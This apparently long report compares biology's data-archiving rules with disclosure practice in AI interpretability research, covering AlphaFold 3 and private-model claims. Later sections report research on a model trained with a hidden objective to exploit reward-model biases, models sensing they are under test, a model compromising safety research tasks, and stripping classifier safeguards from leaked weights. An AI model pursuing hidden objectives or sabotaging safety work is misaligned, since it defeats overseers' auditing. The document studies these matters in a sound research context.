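Computing conferences leave most decisions about release to authors. But for certain kinds of data, many biology journals refuse to publish a paper until its authors have placed the data in a public archive. *Sharing and re-use of phylogenetic trees (and associated data) to facilitate synthesis* distinguishes this rule from the older policy of asking authors to share data on request, which often ends in delay or refusal. Archiving makes the data accessible in advance through a third party, so readers don't depend on the authors' goodwill.

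The procedure is similar across fields. The author uploads the data, and the archive's staff or software check that the files are readable and complete. The archive then issues an accession number, a permanent label for that record, which the author prints in the paper. Authors can usually keep the record private until the paper appears. The editor only has to confirm that the number is there. For example, 7PNM is the Protein Data Bank's accession number for the structure of a coronavirus spike protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024) identifies this structure and 21 others by accession number, and anyone can download the files.

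### Sequences, structures and gene activity

GenBank, the US public archive of DNA sequences, opened in 1982. At first, its staff copied sequences from printed journals, and they soon fell behind. In the late 1980s, *Nucleic Acids Research* and other journals began requiring authors to submit the sequences themselves. GenBank exchanges records daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan, so authors need to deposit a sequence in only one of them. Staff check submissions for faults such as stray DNA from laboratory tools, but they do not repeat the sequencing.

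The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, had a stricter rule. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, its leaders agreed on the Bermuda principles, which said that laboratories should release any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. The main funders then made rapid release a condition of their grants. Laboratories therefore had to release their data before making any claims about them, whether or not they planned a paper. Funders could check compliance by comparing what a laboratory had promised to sequence with what had appeared in the archive.

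The Protein Data Bank started in 1971 with seven structures. A protein structure is a list of atomic positions that researchers fit to measurements, most often the pattern X-rays make when they pass through a crystal. Depositing structures was voluntary until about 1990, when the International Union of Crystallography, journals and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to require it. Researchers could at first withhold the positions for a year after publication, but leading journals stopped allowing this in the late 1990s. Since 2008, the archive has also required the measurements used to determine the positions.

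With the measurements also deposited, other researchers could check whether the experiment supported a structure, and not just whether it was physically plausible, which they could judge from the atomic positions. In 2007, Bert Janssen and colleagues examined the deposited measurements behind a structure of C3b, an immune protein, that *Nature* had published the year before. The measurements lacked the signal that water in a real crystal produces. *Nature* eventually retracted the paper.

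The archive's software now also writes a validation report for each structure. The report lists atoms that are too close together and bonds with unlikely angles, shows how well the model fits the data, and ranks the structure against others in the archive. Some journals require authors to submit the report with the manuscript, so reviewers can see any faults without special software.

Gene-activity chips, or microarrays, needed a different kind of rule. A DNA sequence means roughly the same thing to everyone who reads it, whereas a table of brightness values from a chip is useless to someone who doesn't know which spot stands for which gene or which sample came from a patient. The MIAME standard, which a society of microarray researchers published in 2001, therefore lists six things to report:

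- the raw data from each chip;
- the processed data behind the conclusions;
- a description of each sample;
- the design of the experiment;
- the identity of each spot on the chip;
- the laboratory and data-processing methods.

According to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the *Nature* journals adopted MIAME in 2002 and required authors to deposit their microarray data in one of three public archives before submitting a manuscript.

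| Data | Who imposed the rule | What authors deposit | What someone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | Journals; for the Human Genome Project, funders | The sequence and a description of its source | The archive checks the format and obvious contamination; the journal checks for an accession number |
| Protein structures | Journals, the NIH and later the archive itself | Atomic positions and, since 2008, the measurements behind them | Software checks the geometry and the fit to the data |
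| Microarrays | Journals, using a standard that researchers wrote | Raw and processed data, with the descriptions in MIAME | Archive staff check that the parts are present |

None of these checks tests the paper's conclusion. An archive can confirm that a structure fits its measurements, but reviewers and later researchers have to judge whether the structure explains a disease.

### How often outsiders could repeat microarray analyses

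Three years after the *Nature* journals adopted MIAME, outsiders still could not repeat most of the microarray analyses sampled from one of them, *Nature Genetics*. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009) chose one table or figure from each of 18 articles that the journal had published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce each one.

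| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly or with some discrepancies | 6 |
| Not reproduced | 10 |

Reproduction failed mainly because the data were unavailable, despite the rule. When the teams had data but got different numbers, the causes were usually incomplete labels and vague descriptions of the processing. Ioannidis and colleagues showed that outsiders could not tell whether the ten analyses were right, not that the analyses were wrong. The rates are rough because the sample was 18 articles from one journal, but that journal, though demanding, had plainly not enforced its written rule.

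Missing data and vague processing call for different remedies. An editor can discover missing data in a minute by following the accession number. Vague processing is harder to spot because every required part may be present, and someone has to attempt the analysis to find the missing step. An interpretability paper could likewise leave out the dictionary, or include it but omit the constant used to scale the activations.

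Deposited files can also be too poor to use. *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution* concludes that some publicly archived datasets are of little use for reproducing studies or carrying out new ones, although it suggests that fairly little effort would improve them considerably.

When deposited data are usable, outsiders can do more than repeat the original analysis. In a microarray study with few samples and thousands of genes, a gene can move from first to thousandth place in the ranking by chance. *Meta-analysis of archived DNA microarrays identifies genes regulated by hypoxia* used public archives to reanalyse several datasets from scratch and combine them, which makes such chance results easier to recognise. Missing deposits limit this work. *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women*, a study of muscle tissue from the womb, identified ten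 earlier microarray studies but could obtain raw data for only two.

### Journals that require deposit and journals that recommend it

In January 2011, several evolutionary biology journals adopted the Joint Data Archiving Policy, which makes public data archiving a condition of publication. Other journals in the field recommended archiving or had no policy. Vines, Andrew and colleagues used this difference to test the effect of such policies in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* (2013).

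Vines and colleagues checked whether the genetic data used in papers from 12 journals, published in 2011 or 2012, were online. They included only papers that had used STRUCTURE, a common program in population genetics. Its input is a simple table that is easy to upload, so differences between journals in data sharing were unlikely to reflect differences in the data.

| Journal policy | Journals | Papers | Data online |
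|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 88 | 3 (3%) |
| Archiving recommended | 4 | 89 | 10 (11%) |
| Archiving required | 2 | 16 | 6 (38%) |
| Archiving required, with a statement in the paper saying where the data are | 2 | 35 | 34 (97%) |

The paper's best-known result is that the strictest policy raised the odds of finding the data online 974-fold. Odds are the number of papers with data online divided by the number without, which was 3/85 with no policy and 34/1 under the strictest one. The ratio of these odds is 963, and the statistical model, which allows for differences between journals, gives 974. The share of papers with data online rose from 3% to 97%, or about 28-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 98 to 9,699, so the effect is large but its size is very uncertain. For journals that only recommended archiving, the odds were 3.6 times the odds with no policy,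 and the confidence interval includes no effect.

*PLoS One* had a long data-sharing policy, but not a firm one. The policy ran to more than 1,000 words and named suitable archives, yet the data were online for only 6 of the journal's 51 papers.

The journals with strict rules were more prestigious on average than the others, and prestigious journals tend to have higher archiving rates. A comparison over time helps rule out prestige as the main explanation for the strict journals' higher rates. In 2010, before the policy took effect, none of the 27 eligible papers in three of the four strict journals had archived data. After it took effect, 13 of 23 did, although the journals' prestige had barely changed.

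The evidence for the statement itself is weaker, because only two journals required one and 28 of the 35 papers came from *Molecular Ecology*, where Vines worked in the editorial office. Its staff may have pursued missing data more energetically than other journals did, which would explain part of the result. Still, the statement could plausibly help because it gives an editor something definite to check.

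Microarray datasets were also more often available online when journals had stronger policies. Vines and colleagues cite a study by Piwowar and Chapman of 397 datasets from 20 journals, in which about 20% were online if the journal had no policy, just over 30% if it had a weak one and more than 50% if it had a strong one.

Authors may also deposit only part of what a rule is meant to cover. Biologists infer evolutionary trees from alignments, sets of DNA sequences with matching positions lined up. *The Dawn of Open Access to Phylogenetic Data* found that the US National Science Foundation's archiving requirement led to a sharp rise in deposited alignments but not in deposited trees. Studies funded by the foundation were more likely than others to archive something but less likely to archive everything. Studies in journals with the joint policy were more likely to archive something and also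 more likely to archive everything. If an interpretability rule required "code and data", authors might similarly upload prompts and scripts but leave out the dictionary.

### What happens when data are "available on request"

Many papers promise that the authors will share their data with anyone who asks. Several teams have tested this by writing to them.

Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked for data from ten papers in two medical journals that required authors to share. Four authors refused, and all four still refused when reminded of the rule. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes emails to authors whose articles had indicated that their data were available. In the largest test, *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and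 Puljak examined every article that 333 open-access journals from one publisher issued in January 2019, and wrote to the authors who had stated that they would share. *Data sharing statements* reports a similar test in clinical research. Vines and colleagues emailed authors in two of the journals that recommended archiving, up to three times over three weeks.

| Test | Requests | Replies | Data sent or offered |
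|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and Vickers | 10 | 5 | 1 (10%) |
| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 | 16 | 6 (16%) |
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 254 | 123 (7%) |
| *Data sharing statements* | 419 | 137 | 43 (10%) |
| Vines and colleagues | 57 | About 40 | 34 (60%) |

In the clinical test, another 49 authors agreed to share data under certain conditions. Just over half of them mentioned ethical or legal limits, and 15 described the data as proprietary.

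Patient data explain part of the gap between the last row and the others. Vines and colleagues requested small tables, mostly about plants and animals, from papers at most two years old. One author had already lost the data within a year of publication, and the reminders annoyed some authors. Interpretability artifacts rarely contain patient data, so a success rate nearer 60% may be realistic when the model is public. Companies would probably object that their data are proprietary more often than biologists do.

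The contact details in a paper may not help much either. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 29% of requests to authors of brain-imaging studies produced something useful. A reply was less likely when the request went to the address printed in the paper or when the requester and the author did not know each other. A rule that relies on requests therefore favours well-connected researchers, who may be the least inclined to challenge a colleague's result.

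Requiring a data-sharing statement achieves little if authors can promise anything in it. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 trials from before such a policy with 65 from after it. Data were available for two trials in each group. Only 11 of the later papers included a statement, and five of these offered data on request. The researchers followed the stated procedure for all five but could not reach any of the teams. In evolutionary biology, by contrast, authors had to state where the data were already stored.

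Researchers do not always keep promises to share data. Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites a study of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020, in which 9% pledged to make all their data public and only 3% did so.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and other researchers adapted it for uses the company had not planned. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code or weights.

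DeepMind instead offered a website where researchers could request ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test the model on a new drug. The paper came with pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols) and the model's predictions for PoseBusters, a standard test of how well a program places small molecules on proteins. Outsiders could therefore check how DeepMind had scored those predictions, but could not generate them again. Even if the website had accepted the molecules, predicting each of the 428 PoseBusters structures once would have taken 43 days.

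Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 3 paper, repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and that they did not show him the revised manuscript. He and nine others, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote to *Nature*. In their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that the restricted website would make it hard to tell whether the result matched the original. They thought the paper disclosed enough for a company announcement but not for a scientific publication. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

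*Nature* and DeepMind gave different reasons for withholding the code. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal weighs factors including biosecurity and ethics, and that authors can supply alternatives such as pseudocode. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports a commercial reason from DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who said the company had to avoid compromising Isomorphic's ability to develop drugs. DeepMind's John Jumper reportedly said that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. If the developers saw little danger, biosecurity is a weak explanation for the exception.

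A *Nature* editorial on 22 May made a better argument. Most research worldwide is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so a journal that insists on full release may get no paper. The critics objected to a double standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told GEN that academics must supply their code but an industrial laboratory need not, and warned that this could lower standards across the field. *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion piece by Bryce Johnson in Undark, suggested that DeepMind could have posted the work as a preprint until the materials were ready. That would have made the findings public without the journal's endorsement.

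Within days, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind changed course and promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Later that month, an *Addendum* to the paper (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) recorded the release of the inference code, which runs a trained model. Researchers who wanted to train their own version still had to build one, as AlQuraishi's group and its partners set out to do with OpenFold3-preview (2025).

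Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights limits them to non-commercial organisations and forbids users to share them outside their organisation or train a similar model on the output. Google decides who gets a copy, and each copy contains an identifier that links it to the person who requested it. Google DeepMind first released the code under a licence that also ruled out commercial use. Its repository now offers the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the terms for the weights still apply.

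*Nature* could make this exception because its rule for code was much looser than its rule for protein structures. Its written policy required authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", but editors could decide otherwise, and Skipper said the policy was to make code available on reasonable request. There was no archive for models, and no accession number that a paper needed before publication. *CODE beyond FAIR* describes a similar earlier dispute, in which critics attacked an AI paper by McKinney and colleagues for its missing code and *Nature* then changed its policy.

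The later release doesn't show whether *Nature* was right. If the editors had insisted, DeepMind might have taken the paper elsewhere or released the model six months sooner. The editors made an exception for one of the year's most prominent results, which outsiders had the strongest reasons to want to check. Interpretability venues could face the same choice when a large company submits a striking claim about its own model.

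AlphaFold 3 itself depended on deposited data, since DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* says the data bank would cost an estimated $20 billion to replace and exists mostly because of public funding.

### What made deposition work

Deposition rules succeeded where authors had a standard file format, a funded archive and no comparable journal that would publish their work without deposition. Interpretability partly meets the first two conditions.

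| Condition | Biology | Dictionaries | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format | Yes, for sequences and structures; MIAME for microarrays | Common file types for the numbers, but no agreed description to go with them | No agreed format |
| Funded archive | Public archives with specialist staff | Company hosting sites and general research archives | Mostly code repositories |
| Journals acting together | Yes | No | No |

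Dictionaries are easy to store, but they have no equivalent of MIAME to specify what someone needs to know to use them, such as the exact model and layer, the normalisation constant and the training text. A short list of these requirements would fit Lan and colleagues' advice that interpretability guidelines should set only minimal requirements.

Circuits are further from having a standard format, because papers differ in which components they list and how they ablate the rest. To agree on a format, researchers would have to settle these differences, perhaps too early, or at least state their choices.

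Interpretability researchers often put code on GitHub. *Developing a modern data workflow for regularly updated data* points out that owners can delete a GitHub repository at any time, so it cannot serve as an archive. The paper recommends copying each version to Zenodo, a general research archive that gives every version a permanent identifier. Researchers could already deposit most dictionaries there. Specialist staff would check that a dictionary loads and matches its description, but Zenodo does not.

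A specialist archive need not be expensive. Vines and colleagues cite an estimate that Dryad, an archive for ecology and evolution, costs about $400,000 a year to run, including adding 10,000 new datasets a year, or $40 per dataset. Dictionaries are much larger than most of Dryad's files and would cost more to keep, but interpretability produces far fewer than 10,000 papers a year. The archive could also copy the validation report. Its software could run each new dictionary on a fixed sample of text and measure how well it rebuilds the activations, how many features are dead and how often each of the others is active. This would add no work for authors, and reviewers could compare dictionaries on equal terms.

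Interpretability most lacks joint action. A single conference that required deposit would risk losing papers to its rivals, so it mattered that the evolutionary biology journals introduced their policy together. An agreement among only a few conferences would cover much of the field, but not the work that companies publish on their own websites.

Biologists also had a selfish reason to support their archives, because each new sequence makes GenBank more useful to everyone who searches it, including depositors. A dictionary is tied to one model and loses much of its value when researchers move on to another. Some, such as the public dictionaries for Llama and Gemma models, have been widely reused, but most would probably attract only a few people checking a claim. An archive of dictionaries would therefore depend more on enforcement than GenBank does.

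### A duty that depends on the type of data

Biology's deposition rules apply regardless of how much a paper claims. Researchers who determine a protein's structure must deposit it whether they describe a single fold or announce the cause of a disease. An editor only has to check whether the paper reports a new structure, and two editors will almost always agree. Authors cannot avoid the rule by writing "is associated with" instead of "causes". A rule based on wording could be avoided that way, and it would be harder to apply consistently, since even language models with a shared codebook often disagreed about how strong a claim was.

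A deposition rule based on data types covers only the types it lists. The Protein Data Bank's requirements applied to the structures on which DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3, but no equivalent requirement applied to the model. Such a rule also requires too little disclosure for sweeping claims. Researchers could deposit a dictionary without saying how many features they had searched, or a circuit without reporting the tests it had failed.

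A venue could combine the two approaches. Any paper that reports results from a new dictionary would deposit the dictionary with a short standard description, however modest its conclusions. The strength of the claim would determine only the additional materials, such as search records, negative cases and data typical of real use. Disagreements about wording would matter less because the most important file would already be public. The drawback is that exploratory papers would have to release more than under a purely graded rule. If the authors have already saved the dictionary in a common format, this might take only an upload and a page of description.

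## Claims about models whose weights stay private

Deposition rules assume that authors are free to deposit what they used. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret, so nobody else can test a feature or a circuit on a new input. Some of the strongest interpretability claims concern such models, including Anthropic's claims about features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A graded rule therefore has to specify what a developer may reasonably withhold and which claims the developer can still support in other ways.

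### Which reasons cover which artifacts

Developers have a commercial reason to keep weights private, because weights are expensive to produce and anyone with a copy could run the model without paying the developer. This reason weakens as a model ages, so a venue could accept a promise to release the weights once the developer retires the model, but old weights may still reveal design choices that the developer uses in newer models. Each extra copy also adds a risk of theft, even if it goes to a trusted reviewer. Having reviewers work on the developer's own machines removes much of that risk, because they never hold a copy.

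Misuse is a stronger reason to keep weights private for the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable has safeguards against dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that block an exchange, so someone who held the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Nobody can recall weights after publishing them. The misuse argument is much weaker for a small model that is several years old.

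Governments may also restrict access. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from accessing the two earlier models. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for everyone.

A dictionary is less dangerous to release than the model's weights because its encoder needs activations as input, and only the model produces those. Someone who wanted to switch off refusals with a feature would have to change the activations of a running model. But a dictionary reveals how many activations the model has at a layer, and developers guard such figures closely. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the computing budget for its GPT-4 study only as a fraction of what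 GPT-4's initial training took, and locates the layer only as five sixths of the way through the network.

A dictionary released without its model is also of little use to someone checking a claim. They can tell whether several features point in nearly the same direction, but not when any of them is active.

Some newer tools cannot be separated from the model at all. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short description in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two language models. The verbalizer, *V*, writes a description of the activations *x*, and the reconstructor, *R*, tries to recover *x* from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

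‖x − R(V(x))‖².

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor needs only the layers up to the one that produced *x*. Publishing an NLA for a Claude model would therefore mean publishing an altered copy of Claude.

Code and prompts raise smaller problems. Analysis code may depend on a company's internal software, but the company can rewrite it for an open model. Once a safety test is public, its text can enter the training data of later models and make their results on that test misleading. Publishing transcripts of real conversations can expose the people in them.

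| Artifact | Main reasons to withhold it | What the developer could release instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Commercial value, theft, misuse | The exact version name, and supervised access for reviewers |
| NLA of a private model | The same as for weights | Training code and the descriptions it wrote |
| Dictionary | Reveals the model's dimensions | Feature activations on an agreed set of texts |
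| Code | Depends on internal software | A version for an open model |
| Test prompts | Later models may train on them | A sample now and the rest when the test retires |
| User transcripts | Privacy | Counts, and transcripts that staff wrote |

A developer with a good reason to withhold weights may still have no good reason to withhold prompts or a record of its failed tests.

### What the laboratories released

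OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported finding 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, it published only a web page of passages that activated the features. This page had the same limits as Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases cover open models. The first, according to *Making LLMs Explainable*, covered the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the collection to every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, under a licence that permits reuse. They also dealt with two of the difficulties described earlier by rescaling the finished dictionaries, so that users need no separate normalisation constant, and by training some dictionaries from several random seeds, so that others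 can check whether a feature reappears. The main gap is the dictionaries' training text, which came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data and is not public.

Few outsiders could have produced the Gemma Scope 2 collection themselves. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes DeepMind as saying the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has given lower priority to basic research on SAEs but hopes others will find the tools useful.

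Anthropic has twice published a finding about Claude and released the tools for other models. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which map how features lead to a particular output, and a companion paper applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then released a software library and an interactive website for open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the release of its training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models.

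| Release | Model behind the main claims | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Code; GPT-2 small autoencoders; a browser of GPT-4 features | GPT-4's weights and autoencoders |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | Gemma 2 and 3, both open | Dictionaries; for Gemma 3, also tools that span several layers | Text used to train the dictionaries |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Library and website for open models | Claude's weights and the tools trained on it |
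| Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and other Claude models | Code and NLAs for open models | Claude's weights and NLAs |

### The same method on an open model

An open-model release supports claims about a method. Outsiders can learn whether the code runs, whether it finds the kind of structure the developer describes, and how often it goes wrong on the open model. They learn very little about the finding on the private model, because that finding is about the private model's particular weights.

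Two models from the same company can respond differently to the same test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model's activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible end to the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description of the activations at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and converted it back into activations. When they replaced the original activations with these, Haiku consistently ended the couplet with "mouse", but Opus 4.6 did not. Adding the difference between the edited and unedited versions instead worked on Opus only about half the time. The choice of layer may explain the contrast, since for Haiku they used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. If results on Haiku don't reliably predict results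 on Opus, results on a Gemma model are unlikely to predict them any better.

Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders needed more features to reconstruct the activations of larger models in the GPT-4 family with the same accuracy. An autoencoder that works well on GPT-2 small therefore does not show how much of GPT-4 a similar one would miss.

The released tool may also differ from the private one. Half of the activations in the main stage of training the open-model NLAs came from chats, while about 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining data. An error rate that outsiders measure on the open NLAs may therefore not hold for the Claude NLAs.

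Failures on open models are more informative. NLAs sometimes invent details. One said a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. If outsiders found that the released NLAs often describe ordinary conversations as tests, Anthropic's claims about Claude's awareness of being tested would need more support, even though they had not examined Claude.

### An independent rebuild

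Outsiders who cannot rebuild Claude can sometimes build another model with the property that a claim concerns. For example, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective as a test for auditors, and Anthropic kept the model private. Its objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) describes an open version built from Llama 3.3 70B.

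The work falls between a reproduction and a replication. Sheshadri and colleagues used the original team's synthetic documents, which describe 52 supposed biases of reward models. For the later stages, they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which takes simpler software than the reinforcement learning Marks and colleagues had used. The new model also exploited biases left out of this later training. This supports the claim that such training can give a model a broad objective, not just a list of habits.

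Other results differed in the rebuild. When Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on their finished model and got rates near zero. With a true rate of 1.2%, 100 attempts would reveal nothing about 30% of the time, so the first difference could easily be chance. The second is too large for that and might come from the different base model or the different training, which one rebuild cannot separate.

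The rebuild also lets outsiders examine a disagreement about SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in a public dictionary that was active when their model exploited several unrelated biases, and suggested that ordinary SAEs might help auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE for the Claude version did not reliably help AI agents find the objective. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, and before they trained the model, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. They did not test whether auditors who didn't know what to look for would have noticed it.

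Anyone can now run that test and try NLAs on the rebuilt model. Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs found the Claude model's objective 12% to 15% of the time without seeing its training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without them. Anthropic's NLA started from the altered Claude model, so a fair comparison would need an NLA trained from the altered Llama. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of NLA training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Llama 3.3 70B would need more, but a well-funded university group could probably afford it. Success would support the claim that NLAs help uncover this kind of objective, though not the exact percentages for Claude.

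### Hosted access to internals

With hosted access, outsiders could test the private model itself. The software for this exists. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a service on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, that runs Anthropic's released NLAs on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, which is enough to sample 50 tokens from each of at most 30 transcripts. But anyone can download both models, so the service saves users the cost of hardware without exposing anything private. None of the releases above offered such a service for a commercial model.

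Users could settle important questions about a private model through quite a narrow service. To test a deception feature, a user would submit text and receive only the feature's activation at each token. The user could then measure how often the feature is active on honest answers, including honest answers about lying, without learning the model's dimensions. To test a causal claim, the user would also need to set the feature to a chosen value and see the model's answer, and to do the same with unrelated features. The developer could keep its usual safeguards on those answers, since steering might weaken refusals. To check that a circuit is complete, users would need to ablate any set of components, and a developer might reasonably object that this exposes too much of the design.

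Users would also have to trust that the server runs the model in the paper. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights and dictionary, which would prevent it from quietly changing the files later, but only someone with access to the machines could confirm that the server was using those files.

Ordinary access through a company's public interface is a poor substitute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after hidden instructions had indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They note that the result appears not to replicate through the public interface, because it depends on sampling settings and small numerical details. The public product may also switch models. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards, a blocked question about biology or AI research went to Claude Opus 5 instead. Simula criticised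 an earlier safeguard for reducing performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, and Anthropic soon made that safeguard visible.

Access can also end without warning. The export-control shutdown would have stopped any outside test in progress, but files that someone has already downloaded remain available.

### Review under confidentiality

An outside body that signs a confidentiality agreement could inspect the weights, the dictionary, the search records and the code. Such a review could support stronger claims than any other substitute for release, including that a circuit is complete. Other readers would learn only that the reviewers had obtained the result, so they would need to know the terms of the review. The review is much stronger evidence if the reviewers chose their own prompts, saw the tests that failed and could publish a negative conclusion without the developer's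 approval.

Developers already give outside testers some confidential access. Anthropic reports that external evaluators tested several versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and that their input contributes to its launch decisions. The findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Those findings concern what the model can do. Checking an interpretability claim would require a separate review with access to activations.

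System cards sometimes contain unfavourable findings. According to Simula, the system card for Mythos 5 includes a result from the UK's AI Security Institute that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also complains that the card gave such setbacks little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. A reviewer who publishes a separate statement would avoid this problem.

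### Activations or logs alone

The least demanding substitute is to publish the model's recorded activations. Suppose a developer releases them for 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each, from a layer with 4,096 activations per token. The release would contain about 2.5 billion numbers and take up 5 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the feature's encoder weights, outsiders could recompute when the feature was active, try other thresholds and train a simple probe for comparison. They could not test a new sentence or an intervention. They would also depend on the developer's choice of answers, unless an outside group supplied the texts.

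NLA descriptions of activations sometimes quote the original text word for word, and they can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation. A developer should therefore treat activations from private conversations as carefully as the conversations themselves.

Logs contain less but can still expose a weak measurement. To detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA description of each. They counted the whole transcript if the grader flagged even one description. If the grader wrongly flags a share *q* of descriptions, independently of one another, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake is

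1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

If the grader made one mistake in 1,000 descriptions, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and at six in 1,000 it would wrongly flag about 26%. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website. The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that random mistakes are rare, but they could be more common on text that resembles a benchmark. The researchers published the grader's instructions and found that the grader agreed with their own judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions. That check is too small and too coarse to rule out an error rate of six in 1,000.

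They also have better evidence than the raw percentage. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Publishing all 50 descriptions and grades for each transcript would help further, because outsiders could regrade the descriptions and see how many were flagged. A transcript with ten flags is much harder to dismiss than a transcript with one.

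A venue could base the wording of a claim on what is released in place of the weights. Suppose a developer says that feature F in its private model is active on 2% of honest answers.

| What the developer offers | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The same method on an open model | "The method finds features of this kind in Gemma 3." |
| An independent rebuild | "Another model trained in this way has a similar feature." |
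| Hosted access | "Outsiders found F active on 2% of the honest answers they tried." |
| Confidential review | "Reviewers with full access confirmed the 2% figure." |
| Activations | "F is active on 2% of these 3,000 honest answers." |
| Logs | "The developer's records match the figure it published." |

### Interpretability findings in system cards

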